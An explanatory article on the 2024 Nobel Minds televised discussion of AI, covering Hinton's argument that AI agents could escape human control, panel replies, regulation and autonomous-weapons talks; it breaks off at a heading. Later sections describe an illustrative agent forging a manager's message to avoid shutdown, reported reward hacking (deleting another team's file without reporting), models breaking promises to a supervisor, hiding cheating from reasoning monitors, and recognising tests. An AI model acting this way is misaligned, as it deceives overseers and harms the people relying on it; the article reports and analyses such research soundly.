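# Nobel Minds 2024: the Nobel laureates' televised discussion of artificial intelligence

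## What was Nobel Minds 2024, and who took part?

Nobel Minds is a television discussion in which some of the year's new Nobel laureates talk about their work. Swedish Television (SVT) and the BBC make it jointly as part of Nobel Week, the lectures, receptions and ceremonies held in Stockholm each December. Six laureates, four scientists and two economists, took part in the 2024 edition. They spent much of the hour on artificial intelligence (AI), largely because AI was central to two of the year's prizes, as Cristianini (2024) pointed out in a newspaper column that October. The physics prize had gone to two pioneers of machine learning, and half of the chemistry prize to the makers of an AI program.

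The Nobel Prize's press pack, *Nobel Week Stockholm 2024* (2024), dates the televised round table to the 1960s. According to the trade magazine Meetings International, it began as a radio programme in 1959, has been on television since the mid-1960s, and has been called Nobel Minds since 2004, when the BBC and SVT began producing it together. Swedes know it as *Snillen spekulerar*, roughly "Geniuses speculate", the title used in the Swedish version of the press pack, the Nobel Prize's *Nobelveckan Stockholm 2024* (2024).

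The format has changed little. Zeinab Badawi of the BBC chaired the 2024 discussion. She also chaired the 2009 edition, in which ten laureates shared 49 minutes, according to the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh's catalogue entry *Nobel Minds 2009*. The 2024 edition had six people and about the same running time, which left more time for argument. Lucy Hockings, also of the BBC, hosted the 2025 edition, according to the newsletter *Nobel minds in discussion*.

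The laureates recorded the discussion on 9 December 2024, the day before they received their medals. Matti (2024), writing for the University of Toronto's news service a week later, confirms the date and the six speakers. They met in the Bernadotte Library in Stockholm's Royal Palace, which houses more than 100,000 books that once belonged to Swedish kings and queens. Crown Princess Victoria and Prince Daniel sat in the audience with the laureates' families and friends and a group of students from Stockholm.

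The Swedish broadcaster SVT planned to show the programme on SVT2 and its streaming service at 20:00 on 12 December, according to a Nobel Prize press pack issued a week earlier. In Britain, the BBC split the discussion in two. Beebs' *Nobel Minds*, a third-party guide to BBC schedules, lists two 26-minute episodes, both first broadcast at 05:30: "Physics and Chemistry" on 14 December and "Economics and Medicine" on 21 December. SledovaniTV's *Nobel Minds (Physics and Chemistry)* (2024), a Czech television guide, lists another showing of the first episode on BBC News on 15 December.

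The BBC billed only the first episode as being about AI. If its editors followed the order of the conversation, anyone who watched only that episode would have missed the exchange about jobs and inequality, which came up in the economics part.

### The six laureates

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, shared the physics prize with John Hopfield of Princeton. Both worked on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple linked units that learn by adjusting the strength of the links. Hopfield designed a network that can store a pattern and reconstruct it. Hinton built on that design to make the Boltzmann machine, which has two layers of units. According to *Fysikpriset 2024* (2024), a set of teaching slides from the Nobel Prize Museum, users feed information into the "visible" units and read it from them, while the "hidden" units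 affect how the network behaves as a whole. The machine can produce new examples of the kind of thing it has learned from. That week, Hinton gave the museum an early Boltzmann machine, a chip about the size of a postage stamp.

Hinton took part as a critic of the field he had helped to found. He had resigned from Google in 2023 over the dangers of AI. When the Nobel organisation interviewed him three days before the recording, he spent nearly six minutes answering a question about AI's greatest risks, according to the timings in the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). The science writer Philip Ball, in *Who won the Nobel prizes of 2024*, called Hinton's comments on AI's abilities and risks "errant" and worried that the prize would seem to validate them. Ball has a point about prizes in general, because the physics award recognised work on how machines learn, and forecasts about where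 AI will lead should be judged on the reasons given for them.

Demis Hassabis had the most direct stake of the six, because what he said about how AI companies ought to behave also applied to his own. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and in 2024 ran Google DeepMind, the division behind Google's Gemini models. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds up, and its folded shape largely determines what it can do in the body. Finding that shape usually takes expensive laboratory work (Ridler, 2024), so a reliable prediction speeds up the search for drugs.

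David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, won the other half of the chemistry prize. He works on the reverse of Hassabis's problem. He starts with a task, such as breaking down plastic waste, and uses computers to design a protein not found in nature that might do it. He gave the panel this work as an example of the good AI can do.

Gary Ruvkun, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, shared the medicine prize with Victor Ambros. They studied a roundworm one millimetre long and discovered microRNA, a class of tiny molecules that help control which genes are active in a cell. This control is part of why muscle cells and nerve cells behave so differently even though they carry the same genes. Ruvkun's prize had nothing to do with AI, but he had opinions about it, most of them critical of humans.

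Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and James A. Robinson of the University of Chicago shared the economics prize with Simon Johnson, also of MIT. They studied why some countries are rich and others poor. The richest fifth of countries are about 30 times richer than the poorest fifth, according to the Nobel Prize's *The economic sciences prize 2024* (2024). The three economists traced much of this gap to institutions, a society's laws and ways of governing, and to how European colonisers had set them up. The idea of "inclusive institutions" comes from this work. Acemoglu's subject also included technology, and the day before the recording he gave a prize lecture called "Institutions, Technology and Prosperity", according to the programme in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Lectures 2024* (2024).

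Hopfield, Jumper, Ambros and Johnson did not take part, but each shared a prize with someone who did, so every science prize and the economics prize was represented. The literature laureate, Han Kang, and the peace laureate, Nihon Hidankyo, an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, were not on the panel. It also had no specialist in AI regulation.

### What the panel meant by neural networks, GPT-4 and general intelligence

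Badawi began the physics part by asking Hinton how the human brain works. "We still don't know," he answered, then described what artificial networks had taught researchers about the question. His answer is condensed, and several later arguments depend on it.

A connection is a link between two units of a network, or between two neurons in a brain, and it has a strength: a strong connection lets one unit influence the next a great deal, a weak one hardly at all. An untrained network has more or less random strengths and gives useless answers. To train it, a program shows it an example, compares its answer with the right one, and expresses the error as a number, E. Then, for each connection, the program works out whether E would go up or down if that connection were slightly stronger. It changes the strength a little in the direction that makes E smaller:

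new strength = old strength − (small step) × (change in E per unit change in strength)

The program does this for every connection, moves on to the next example, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. No programmer specifies what any connection is for. Hinton said nobody has found out how the brain decides which connections to strengthen and which to weaken. But if you had any way of knowing that, he said, and applied it to all the connections over lots of examples, you would get systems like GPT-4.

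OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the panel's usual example of a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. For example, if the training text contains "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm" and the network, given the first five words, puts the chance of "Stockholm" at 30%, training adjusts its connections so that the figure would be slightly higher next time. To predict well across science, law, cookery and gossip, the network has to absorb a great deal about them. Further training then turns it into a chatbot that answers questions. The method also helps explain why GPT-4 makes things up, a weakness that came up in the discussion, because a likely continuation of a text is often true but doesn't have to be.

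Hinton said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a big chatbot only a trillion, yet the chatbot holds thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. The trillion figure is an estimate, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model. Hinton took this comparison as a sign that machines had already overtaken people in one respect, the amount of knowledge a single system can hold.

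The panel used "intelligence" to mean more than knowledge. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, including planning, reasoning and inventing. A chess program that beats every human player is far from AGI because it can only play chess. There is no agreed test for AGI, so two people can predict different dates for it partly because they mean different things by the term. Hinton also spoke of future AI systems as agents. An agent acts in the world to reach a goal, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. The main dispute that afternoon was over whether people could stay in charge of agents cleverer than themselves.

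### How the conversation ran

Badawi opened with small talk about fame. Hinton found it annoying that people asked him for selfies in the street, but admitted he would be disappointed if they stopped. Baker had brought 185 people with him to Stockholm. The programme then covered the prizes in physics, chemistry, economics and medicine, in that order. Each part began with a short summary of the winning research, followed by questions to the winners, and the other laureates joined in when they liked.

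The physics part turned into a general debate on AI almost immediately, and laureates from all the prizes took part. It ended with two questions from students. One, from the AI society at KTH, Stockholm's technical university, asked how AI could serve democracy and economic equality. The other, from the Stockholm School of Economics, asked how philosophy and science coexist, and the answers drew mostly on AI, Hassabis and Hinton's field.

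The panel returned to AI several times after that, sometimes because the laureates raised it and sometimes because Badawi did. In the chemistry part, Baker and Hassabis described what protein research might do for medicine and the environment. The discussion then moved to public mistrust of science, the international summits on AI safety, and finally whether anyone should trust the technology companies. In the economics part, the panel discussed colonial history and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore before Badawi reminded them that AI had been "a major theme" of the year's prizes. She asked Robinson whether it could help Africa develop. Her next questions, about democracy and jobs, led to the longest exchange on who would profit from the technology.

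Unlike the rest of the discussion, the medicine part hardly touched on AI. Ruvkun talked about worms, bacteria and his own colour blindness, and a student asked whether microRNA had been an unexpected find. The answer was that it had been completely unexpected. AI came up again briefly at the end, when the laureates discussed their experiences of working outside the mainstream. Hassabis recalled that almost nobody was working on AI when he started DeepMind, and Hinton that other professors had told students that joining him would end their careers. The last question, from a student at the Karolinska Institute, was about motivation when research goes wrong.

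### The surviving record

An official video exists. In December 2024, the front page of the Nobel Prize's website, titled *What does microRNA do?*, invited visitors to watch the six laureates in the programme. The fullest written record is a transcript made by speech-recognition software on Coconote, a note-taking service. It runs without a break from the welcome at the palace to Badawi's farewell, so it seems to follow the whole discussion rather than the BBC's two halves.

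The automatic transcript is a good guide to what the panel discussed and in what order, but it is less reliable for exact words. The software turned Acemoglu into "Asimoglu" and Ruvkun into "Rifkin", and it misspelled the name of Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, in two different ways. Readers can correct mistakes like these, but a dropped "not" or a misheard verb would be much harder to notice, and checking for one requires going back to the video.

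The transcript also has no speaker names, but the conversation often makes clear who is speaking. Badawi tends to call on people by name, and the speaker who mentions working with "Simon, Jim and I" can only be Acemoglu. Some other speakers can be identified by elimination. For example, the laureate who remarks that people calmly accept superior machines must be Baker, because the speaker refers to Hassabis by name, has just heard Ruvkun, and talks before Badawi turns to "you two, the economists", while Hinton was arguing the contrary.

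Some other attributions remain uncertain. Hassabis credits "David" with saying that human beings are very adaptable. He may well have meant Baker, but one of the economists had also just praised human adaptability, and software could easily mishear the name "Daron". Later a laureate, asked whether the public can trust technology companies, objects to being the one to answer: "I don't work for a tech company." The speaker could be Hinton, who had left Google, but almost everyone else at the table could have said the same. Without the video, the line can only be attributed to "one of the laureates".

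## Could AI systems escape human control?

The argument about control began when Badawi asked Hinton, who had described how networks learn, whether they could outsmart people. Hinton replied that they already knew more than people, though GPT-4 was "like a not very good expert at everything". On general intelligence, he said the leading experts he knew, including Hassabis, all believed that machines would become smarter than people and differed only on how long it would take. Hinton didn't know whether machines would then boss people around, and he wanted a lot of research right away on how people could "remain the bosses".

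Hassabis thought Hinton was too impressed by the systems of 2024. In his view, they had plenty of knowledge but were weak at planning, reasoning and creativity. But he expected them to improve fast, so the two men disagreed much more about the present than about the future. Hassabis thought the outcome depended on how people designed the systems and how society decided to use them.

### A trillion connections against 100 trillion

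Hinton's comparison of a chatbot with a brain gets its force from how little space the chatbot has: one trillion connections against 100 trillion, for thousands of times more knowledge. He didn't do the division on air, but it is short. Call the amount one person knows K, and read "thousands of times" cautiously as 1,000:

brain: K ÷ 100 trillion connections

chatbot: 1,000K ÷ 1 trillion connections

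chatbot ÷ brain: 1,000 × 100 = 100,000

On these figures, an average connection in the chatbot holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as an average connection in a brain. The trillion is an estimate, but the ratio would still be 50,000 if the model had two trillion connections, and it would be 200,000 if it had half a trillion.

The meaning of "know" is more of a problem. If knowledge means the kind of thing people write down, the chatbot has far more of it than a person. But people also know how to climb stairs, recognise a friend from behind and tell when a colleague is annoyed, and a large part of the brain is used for seeing and moving. If only one brain connection in 100 stored the kind of facts found in books, the ratio would drop to 1,000. No unit measures both kinds of knowledge, so the calculation roughly illustrates Hinton's point but can't prove it.

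A high ratio also does not show that artificial networks learn better than brains. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has some 40,000 connections for every second of its life, which is a lot for the amount of experience it gets. A chatbot has far fewer connections and learns from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so one would expect each of its connections to store more even if the two learned equally well.

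Hinton was sure that chatbots understand what they have stored, though he acknowledged in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded three days before the programme, that some scientists still call this a statistical trick. Knowledge alone does not give a system control. The books around the panel in the Bernadotte Library contained more than all six laureates knew, yet they pose no such risk. Unlike a library, a chatbot can combine information from many sources to answer a new question, and Hinton's worry about control depends much more on that ability than on how much the chatbot has stored.

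### Replies from the panel

Ruvkun objected that Hinton and Hassabis were overrating humans. He said people also make up plenty of untruths, which social networks spread, so AI doesn't have to be very good to compare well. This is a fair answer to the complaint that GPT-4 invents things, but it doesn't resolve the concern about control. If people are as easily fooled as Ruvkun thinks, a persuasive machine could manipulate them more easily.

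Baker offered what he called a contrarian view, that people have always made things that outdo them, such as cars, planes, calculators and Hassabis's programs for chess and Go, and that they accept this calmly. He didn't think people worried about losing control.

Baker was right that people can control a machine that is better than they are at something, which counts against concluding from GPT-4's knowledge alone that AI will end up in charge. But the machines on his list are safe for reasons that may not apply to more capable AI systems. A car has no goals. A chess program has one and pursues it better than any human player, but it can only choose legal moves. It can't distract its opponent or stop the organisers from switching it off, and it contains no information about either of them. Hinton was worried about systems with a goal, a wide choice of actions and enough understanding of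 people to predict what they will do, and no machine on Baker's list has all three.

Badawi said that control was the key issue, and that although planes fly, a human pilot is still in the cockpit. Pilots stay in charge because they have the ability to tell roughly what the aircraft is doing and the ability to take over, and the aircraft does nothing to prevent them. With AI, people could lose both abilities long before any system resisted them. A system might work too fast for anyone to follow, or do a job that people no longer knew how to do.

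One of the economists, apparently Acemoglu, disagreed with Ruvkun. He was more afraid of the people who control AI than of AI turning on anyone. He said humans are "incredibly underrated" because they are adaptable and creative and, above all, because they learn as groups. This was the best reply to Hinton's comparison of GPT-4 with "any one person". No single person could build an airliner, and it would be fairer to compare GPT-4 with a university or a government. It is less clear how long humans will keep that advantage. Many copies of one model can run at the same time, and every copy has whatever the model learned in training, so AI systems may turn out to be good at working in groups as well.

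### Hinton's argument for a takeover

A few minutes later Hinton explained how people might lose control. He needed only a couple of sentences for it. The systems will be more intelligent than people, they will be agents, and they will work out that they can achieve the goals people gave them better if they "just brush us aside and get on with it". Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

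1. People will build AI systems more intelligent than themselves.
2. Some of these systems will be agents, pursuing goals that people have given them.
3. For many goals, an agent will do better if people can't interfere.
4. An intelligent agent will work this out, and its training will not reliably keep it from acting on it.
5. People will be unable to stop it.

An AI system could escape human control without any malice. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a long computing job by Friday, and an engineer plans to switch the machines off on Thursday for repairs. The agent is more likely to finish on time if it gets the repairs postponed. A sensible employee would ask the engineer, but an agent that cares only about the deadline might forge a message from the engineer's manager. To prevent this, its developers have to make sure it also cares about honesty and about people's right to stop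 it, even when that means failing at the job.

On air, Hinton supported only the claim that people will build such systems, and he did so by citing what experts believe. He gave no reasons for his claims that the systems would be agents and would find people in the way. He didn't say why training would fail to prevent a takeover or why people couldn't stop one.

Hinton had said more about both in the interview three days earlier. He argued that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knew was a baby controlling its mother, and even there the difference in intelligence is small and evolution had to do a lot of work to give the baby that control. The weakness of this argument is that all his cases are animals and people, which nobody designed to be controllable. Hinton anticipated the reply that people can build AI systems to obey. He said that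 nobody programs what a network ends up learning, and that making it behave well is more like bringing up a child, with rewards, punishments and above all good examples. He thought it was a bad idea to train chatbots on everything their makers can get, including "the diaries of serial killers".

The baby is a more hopeful example than Hinton made it sound. A baby controls its mother because she cares about it, not because it is clever. If developers could give AI systems a similar concern for people, the difference in intelligence would matter much less. Hinton seems to have been thinking along these lines at the Nobel banquet the day after the recording. His speech, printed in full in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, called for research on how to prevent these "new beings" from wanting to take control. He also said that companies pursuing quick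 profits would not make safety their top priority, which is a reason to expect training to fall short.

In the interview, Hinton said that people who think a takeover is inevitable are crazy, and so are people who say it will all be fine. He gave a 50% chance that AI smarter than people would arrive in four to 19 years, between late 2028 and late 2043. He said he had once thought such systems were a long way off and wished he had worried sooner. When the Nobel Prize website's interviewer called him in October, he had compared the problem with climate change, where everyone knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon, but he had no such remedy for AI. He told the panel, however, that he expected governments to cooperate against this particular danger.

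### Ethics, consciousness and philosophers

The student from the Stockholm School of Economics then asked about philosophy and science. One laureate saw a deep need for philosophy and hoped that new great philosophers would appear to help people through the next phase of technology. The panel also heard that progress in AI would require a much better understanding of what makes people conscious. Another laureate said that people certainly need ethics, but that consciousness, sentience and subjective experience are a scientific problem, and "we'll be better off without philosophers". Badawi asked if anyone wanted to respond, and nobody did.

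The panel could leave consciousness out of the argument about control. The agent with the Friday deadline needs a goal and a good idea of what its actions will lead to, but whether it feels anything makes no difference to the engineer. Ethics matters more here, because someone has to decide which goals such systems should have and when they should defer to people.

But the dismissal of philosophers was too quick. Scientists can find which brain processes accompany people's reports of their experiences. A chatbot that has learned from human writing will produce similar reports whether or not it experiences anything, so its reports can't settle the matter. Someone then has to argue about what would count as evidence of experience in a machine, which is philosophy even when scientists do it.

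### AI's abilities two years later

Hassabis's list of weaknesses soon became outdated, as he expected. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had been used to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it takes very little time to check and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Systems that can do this are not weak at reasoning, and it would be odd to say they have no creativity.

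AI models do less well at ordinary research work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

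The two sets of results are compatible. A mathematical conjecture poses a precise question, and a computer can often check the answer, whereas Epoch's researchers have to decide what is worth finding out and notice when a first attempt is poor. Hassabis's doubts about planning and imagination therefore still apply to much everyday work. If AGI has to match people at every kind of mental task, Epoch's results suggest that it has not arrived. Hinton's forecast is for a period that begins in 2028, so it is too early to judge.

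Hinton has not become less worried since the discussion. In June 2026 he told an audience in New York that the new beings would soon be much smarter than people, according to the news story *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (2026). Hassabis had told the panel that much depended on how people designed and deployed the systems, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now assesses this in detail in a long chapter called "Loss of Control". The report found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, though it is automating some parts of the work and people remain involved. This matters because systems that could build their own successors would leave people less time to do the research Hinton asked for.

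### How models behaved in tests

The agents Hinton described would put their goals ahead of the people around them, and tests in 2026 found small versions of this. In December the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system or oversteps a limit instead of doing the job properly. The tracker puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent instructed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

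The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers can evidently make this behaviour rare. It is harder to establish why it becomes rare. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, raises the possibility on its *Scheming research* page that models are just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model trying to get a high score will usually behave the same way as one trying to do what its developers intend.

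Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They then trained the copies on invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

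gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards its opposite)

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. A model that ignores the grader and follows its developers would have a gap below zero.

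These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the researchers deliberately set up the conflict, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often a released chatbot lies. The growth of the gap is more worrying, because training meant to make the model more capable also made it more attentive to its grader. A test on another model, gpt-oss-120b, supported the measure. On a harmless question of coding style, Højmark and colleagues found a gap of 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

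This is good evidence for one of the premises Hinton did not defend on air, that training may not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend. He spoke of goals "we gave them", but nobody at OpenAI set out to make o3 seek its grader's approval. It is weaker evidence for the rest of his argument, because a system that seeks its grader's approval remains to some extent under the control of whoever runs the grader. Problems would start where there is no grader, or where the system could tamper with the grading, and Højmark and colleagues give both as reasons for concern.

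One way to catch such a system is to read the reasoning it writes down before it acts, but Google found by accident that training can easily make this reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During this small run, which was not part of any product, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its cheating at the start and 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model continued to mention its cheating about as often as before.

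Google also tested for something closer to what Hinton feared. Dragan and Popa reported that, in tests designed to tempt it, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage the systems that monitor its safety, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The result is only partly reassuring, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. A model that did so here would also have passed.

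## Who might misuse AI, and who would restrain them?

Acemoglu feared the people who control AI more than he feared AI itself. Badawi took him to mean the "Dr. Evils" of science fiction. Someone, evidently Acemoglu, replied that people who think they are doing good also worried him: "I wouldn't put those past doing huge damage."

People who cause harm with AI while meaning well fit poorly with the usual idea of misuse, which is using AI to do harm on purpose. They are also harder to stop than criminals. A fraudster has to hide from the authorities, whereas a government or a large company that is sure of its good intentions may have the authorities on its side.

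Another laureate agreed that the danger lay in people using powerful tools, and named misinformation and autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The discussion then turned to how humans had nearly destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons, without AI, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

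Later, in the chemistry part, one laureate brought up Fritz Haber, who won the 1918 chemistry prize for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. Much of the world's farming depends on fertiliser made from this ammonia. Haber also developed chemical weapons for the German army in the First World War, and the laureate blamed them for "hundreds of thousands" of deaths. That figure is too high, since the usual estimate is about 90,000 gas deaths on all sides, with around a million more people injured.

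Haber fits Acemoglu's description well. He was a patriot who thought gas would help to end the war quickly, and his government supported him. Germany had accepted an 1899 declaration that banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. But at Ypres in 1915, Haber's men released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so German officials could argue that they had fired no projectiles.

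### Who has a reason to regulate AI?

The nuclear example led someone, probably Robinson, to ask Hassabis who has an incentive to regulate AI. Everyone says AI needs regulation, the questioner said, but politicians were playing catch-up and companies "just want to make money and get this stuff out there". Robinson is the likely questioner because Badawi had just asked both economists for their views and only one had answered.

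Hassabis began with the benefits that draw researchers to AI, such as better medicine, and then conceded the point. He called it "a kind of coordination problem", in which everyone would gain from restraint but each has a reason not to go first. A company that spends six extra months on safety tests pays for them alone and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while everyone shares the benefit. He proposed international cooperation and thought there were "a few years" to arrange it. He wanted leading researchers and laboratories to demand it as AGI came closer and they learned more about what it might look like.

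This describes the problem well but leaves open who will solve it. The questioner doubted that companies wanted regulation, yet Hassabis said it was largely up to companies, including his own, to demand it. They have one selfish reason to do so, because a rule that binds every competitor puts each of them at less of a disadvantage than holding back alone. But each will also prefer the rules that its competitors find hardest to meet. Hassabis didn't say who would check that everyone complied, or what would happen if a country refused to join. Waiting for more information about AGI would also use up some of the few years he spoke of.

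### Hinton's two kinds of risk

Badawi asked Hinton whether there was enough international debate. Hinton distinguished the risks from "bad actors", which he thought were more urgent, from the risk of a takeover by AI. His examples of the first were lethal autonomous weapons, cybercrime, dangerous pathogens, fake videos and surveillance, and he expected it to be very hard to get countries to collaborate on them. But he expected countries to cooperate against a takeover because "we're all in the same boat". For example, he said the Chinese Communist Party wants to be in control itself and doesn't want AI to be.

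The reasoning is that a government that builds a better autonomous weapon expects its enemies to suffer the harm, so it has little reason to give the weapon up. But if an AI system took control from people, the government that built it would lose power along with everyone else.

Hinton's forecast doesn't fit all the short-term risks he lists. Governments want autonomous weapons and surveillance for themselves, but hardly any government wants terrorists to make pathogens or criminals to raid its banks. Governments should therefore find it easier to work together against terrorists and criminals. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

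Hinton said that European AI regulations do not apply to military uses, and he took this as a sign that governments meant to go ahead with military AI. When he spoke, Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act did exclude systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording that Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, quotes. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and to hospitals, the Act still applies to the program sold to hospitals. Verfassungsblog adds that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers.

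The exemption is weaker evidence of what governments intend. The Act's explanatory notes, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, justify it partly on the grounds that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. They also describe international law as the proper place for rules about war, but countries have been trying for years to agree on such rules for autonomous weapons.

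### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Midway through a conference in Geneva that November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any country can block a decision. On 21 November, they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

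*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text grew weaker. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the version on the screen still included "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

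Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, and drew partly on talk in the corridors, but the news report describes the same outcome, and advocacy groups quoted there also blamed Russia most. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement". Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, much as the questioner had complained to Hassabis two years earlier. Activists say drones that can strike on their own are already used in a few conflicts, though not widely.

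Hinton's pessimism about weapons has held up. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, which quotes Brekelmans, also notes that the United States and China declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026. American policy has moved towards building more of these weapons. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Trump promised in his 2025 National Security Strategy that the United States would dominate the field. A commission of experts had recommended that year that no AI program ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike.

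### Would fear of a takeover make governments cooperate?

Hinton's case for optimism is that governments will act together because none of them wants to lose control to AI. They probably do share that wish, because rulers who have worked hard to get power seldom want to hand it over. But a government can hate the idea of losing control and still build a dangerous system if it believes the system will obey. It may even think a more powerful AI is the best protection against its rivals.

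The panel's own nuclear example shows the difficulty. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear war, and in 1962 both saw how close they had come to one. The world's stock of nuclear warheads then more than doubled, peaking at about 70,000 in 1986.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen between two countries developing AI. Suppose that a future without a takeover is worth 100 to each country if they stay level, but 120 to the leader and 70 to the other if one gets ahead. A takeover is worth 0 to both. The chance of a takeover is 2% if both hold back, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. Each country's expected result is the chance of avoiding a takeover multiplied by what it would then get. For example, a country that races alone can expect 0.90 × 120 = 108.

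| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 98, B 98 | A 63, B 108 |
| **A races** | A 108, B 63 | A 80, B 80 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (108 against 98) or races (80 against 63). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 80, although each would get 98 if both held back. They race even though each counts a takeover as a total loss, as Hinton assumed.

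With these numbers, Hinton would be right if the risk were above about 18%, because 120 × (1 − risk) would then be below 98 and racing alone would no longer be worthwhile. A country that believed the risk was that high would hold back, provided it could trust the other to do the same. Cooperation therefore depends on how likely governments think a takeover is, and on whether they can check on each other. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or doing ordinary business computing.

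A laureate who argued for optimism in the chemistry part gave Hinton's view some support. When people faced COVID-19 as a common enemy, they quickly developed mRNA vaccines, a technology with no real track record. The laureate expected that other threats would also make people drop "a lot of the silliness" and act correctly. But the virus was already killing people, and a country that developed a vaccine helped itself even if no other country acted. A country that slows its AI research gains much less unless others slow theirs too.

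### Talks between the United States and China

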